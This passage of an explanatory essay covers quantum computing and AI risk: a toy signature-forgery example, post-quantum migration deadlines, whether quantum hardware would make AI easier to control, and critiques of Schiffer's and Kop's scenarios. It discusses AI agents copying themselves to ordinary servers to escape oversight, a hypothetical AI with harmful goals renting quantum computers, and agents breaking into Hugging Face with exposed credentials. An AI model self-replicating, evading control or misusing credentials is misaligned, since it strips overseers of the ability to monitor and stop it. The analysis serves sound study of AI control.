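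2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29

The server cubes the signature and divides by 33 again:

29^3 = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2

This matches the command, so the server carries it out. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7 and sign commands in the operator's name. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so forging a signature this way would take a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm.

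Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, warns in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that such a machine could "take control of or impersonate devices, systems, and people". He adds that none is yet known to exist. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that some industry leaders, including Google, think one could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s.

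The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and which experts believe quantum computers can't break. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first three standards for it in August 2024. One of them relies on a close relative of the learning with errors problem, so a fast quantum solution to learning with errors could undermine both the new access keys and Mahadev's way of checking answers.

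The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) set deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems, except national security systems. NIST issued its final timetable in October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has its own date for the most urgent work, which it repeated after an American advisory about a threat to some cryptography now in use.

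| Deadline | Systems | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | Sensitive US federal systems | Methods for agreeing on secret keys |
| 1 January 2031 | British organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complex technical dependencies | Their highest-priority steps |
| 31 December 2031 | Sensitive US federal systems | Digital signatures |
| End of 2035 | Everything that follows NIST's standards | All remaining vulnerable public-key methods |

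Secret keys probably come first because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer, whereas they can't forge signatures until they have one. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that organisations may still use the old methods between 2030 and 2035 but must judge the risk themselves. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* adds that similar changes in the past took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard. Counting from 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044, so even the 2035 deadline is ambitious. If Google's early date proved right, the machine would arrive before any deadline in the table.

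This danger comes from whoever controls the quantum computer, and that is more likely to be a government than an AI agent. Agents also have easier ways to break into systems. Those that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and post-quantum cryptography would not have stopped them. An organisation that uses AI agents should replace its vulnerable signatures, but careless handling of keys is currently the greater risk.

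### Copying and spreading

In some respects, an AI system that depended on quantum hardware would be easier to control. It could not move to just any server it rented, because few organisations operate quantum computers and the machines need specialised equipment and staff. Those organisations could see who was submitting work and refuse it. There is no such bottleneck for ordinary chips, because companies have installed millions of them.

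The no-cloning theorem might further limit an AI's ability to spread. If a system stored something it had learned only as a quantum state, with no record of how to prepare that state again, it could not copy what it had learned. But an ordinary agent's weights, notes and scaffolding are bits, which anyone can copy. Even a trained quantum circuit's settings are ordinary numbers. An agent that used a quantum processor only as a tool could therefore copy itself to an ordinary server and lose only the processor's help.

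Sevilla and Moreno also suggest that an overseer with a quantum computer might carry out checks that would take an agent without one exponentially longer. But they doubt that people could reliably keep an agent away from quantum computers. Companies already rent out small ones over the internet.

### Warnings of a wider danger

*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (Schiffer, 2022) is about what quantum computers might allow an AI to discover. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Schiffer argues that engineers will probably build large quantum computers this century, because no known physical law prevents it and both companies and governments want them. He also argues that simulating molecules and materials on these machines would speed up research in many fields. He doesn't think codebreaking is likely to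 significantly affect existential risk, because other forms of encryption are available.

For the rest of his argument, Schiffer follows the philosopher Toby Ord in assuming that technology already puts humanity at an unsustainable level of risk, and that faster progress would increase the risk unless governments became better at managing it. In his AI scenario, a system that already has harmful goals and internet access rents a quantum computer and uses it for research that would otherwise require human laboratory workers. He calls this scenario hypothetical and does not explain how the system came to have those goals.

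An AI that needs people to carry out its experiments gives them a chance to notice and refuse, which is important for control. Simulation would remove some of those chances, but not all, because someone still has to make the material or device that a simulation describes.

Schiffer acknowledges that quantum simulation could also reduce existential risk, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines, but he argues that risks should count for more than benefits because humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to give extinction more weight than benefits such as cheaper chemicals. But it doesn't help in weighing a catastrophe that simulation might cause against one that it might prevent, since humanity would get no second chance after either. Whether quantum computers would increase existential risk overall therefore remains an open question.

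Mauritz Kop, who writes on the regulation of quantum technology, goes much further. In *Quantum Event Horizon*, a June 2025 essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, he expected AI agents to become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years. That is plausible if he means ordinary agents that can send work to a quantum processor. But he also writes of agents exponentially more intelligent than people, and he gives no argument that adding a quantum processor would produce them. He says "many experts" believe general AI will need quantum computing, but he doesn't name any.

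Kop's best-supported claim is that measurement disturbs a quantum system and so makes it harder to monitor. He also argues that no person can oversee trillions of operations a second, which is true but applies equally to ordinary chips. He therefore concludes that people should build principles into the system beforehand, in a "quantum-resistant" constitution that a quantum agent could not search for loopholes. Encryption is called "quantum-resistant" when it relies on a specific mathematical problem that appears to be hard for quantum computers. Kop doesn't identify a corresponding problem for a set of ethical principles.

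Kop also imagines many agents forming a single mind through entanglement, a quantum link between the states of separate particles. Physics rules out the communication this would require. If two agents share a pair of qubits with amplitudes of 1/√2 for 00 and 1/√2 for 11, their readings always agree, but each agent sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the other does, so neither can use the pair to send even one bit. They would still need ordinary messages, which people can record. Wadhwa and Kop make a similar mistake in a 2022 *Foreign Policy* article, *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, when they envisage networks that carry quantum data faster than light. Their case for the danger rests mainly on codebreaking, which they explain with the common misconception that a quantum computer rapidly tries every combination.

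To stop a dangerous agent, Kop suggests deliberately disturbing its qubits so that they fall back into a classical state. This would work on the quantum processor, since engineers already struggle most with preventing such disturbances. In the likelier design, though, the agent's goal, memory and access to tools are all in the part that runs on ordinary chips, which would keep running. Kop also proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors could probably keep track of the world's few large quantum computers, but an agent that had lost access to all of them could still do whatever it does on ordinary chips.
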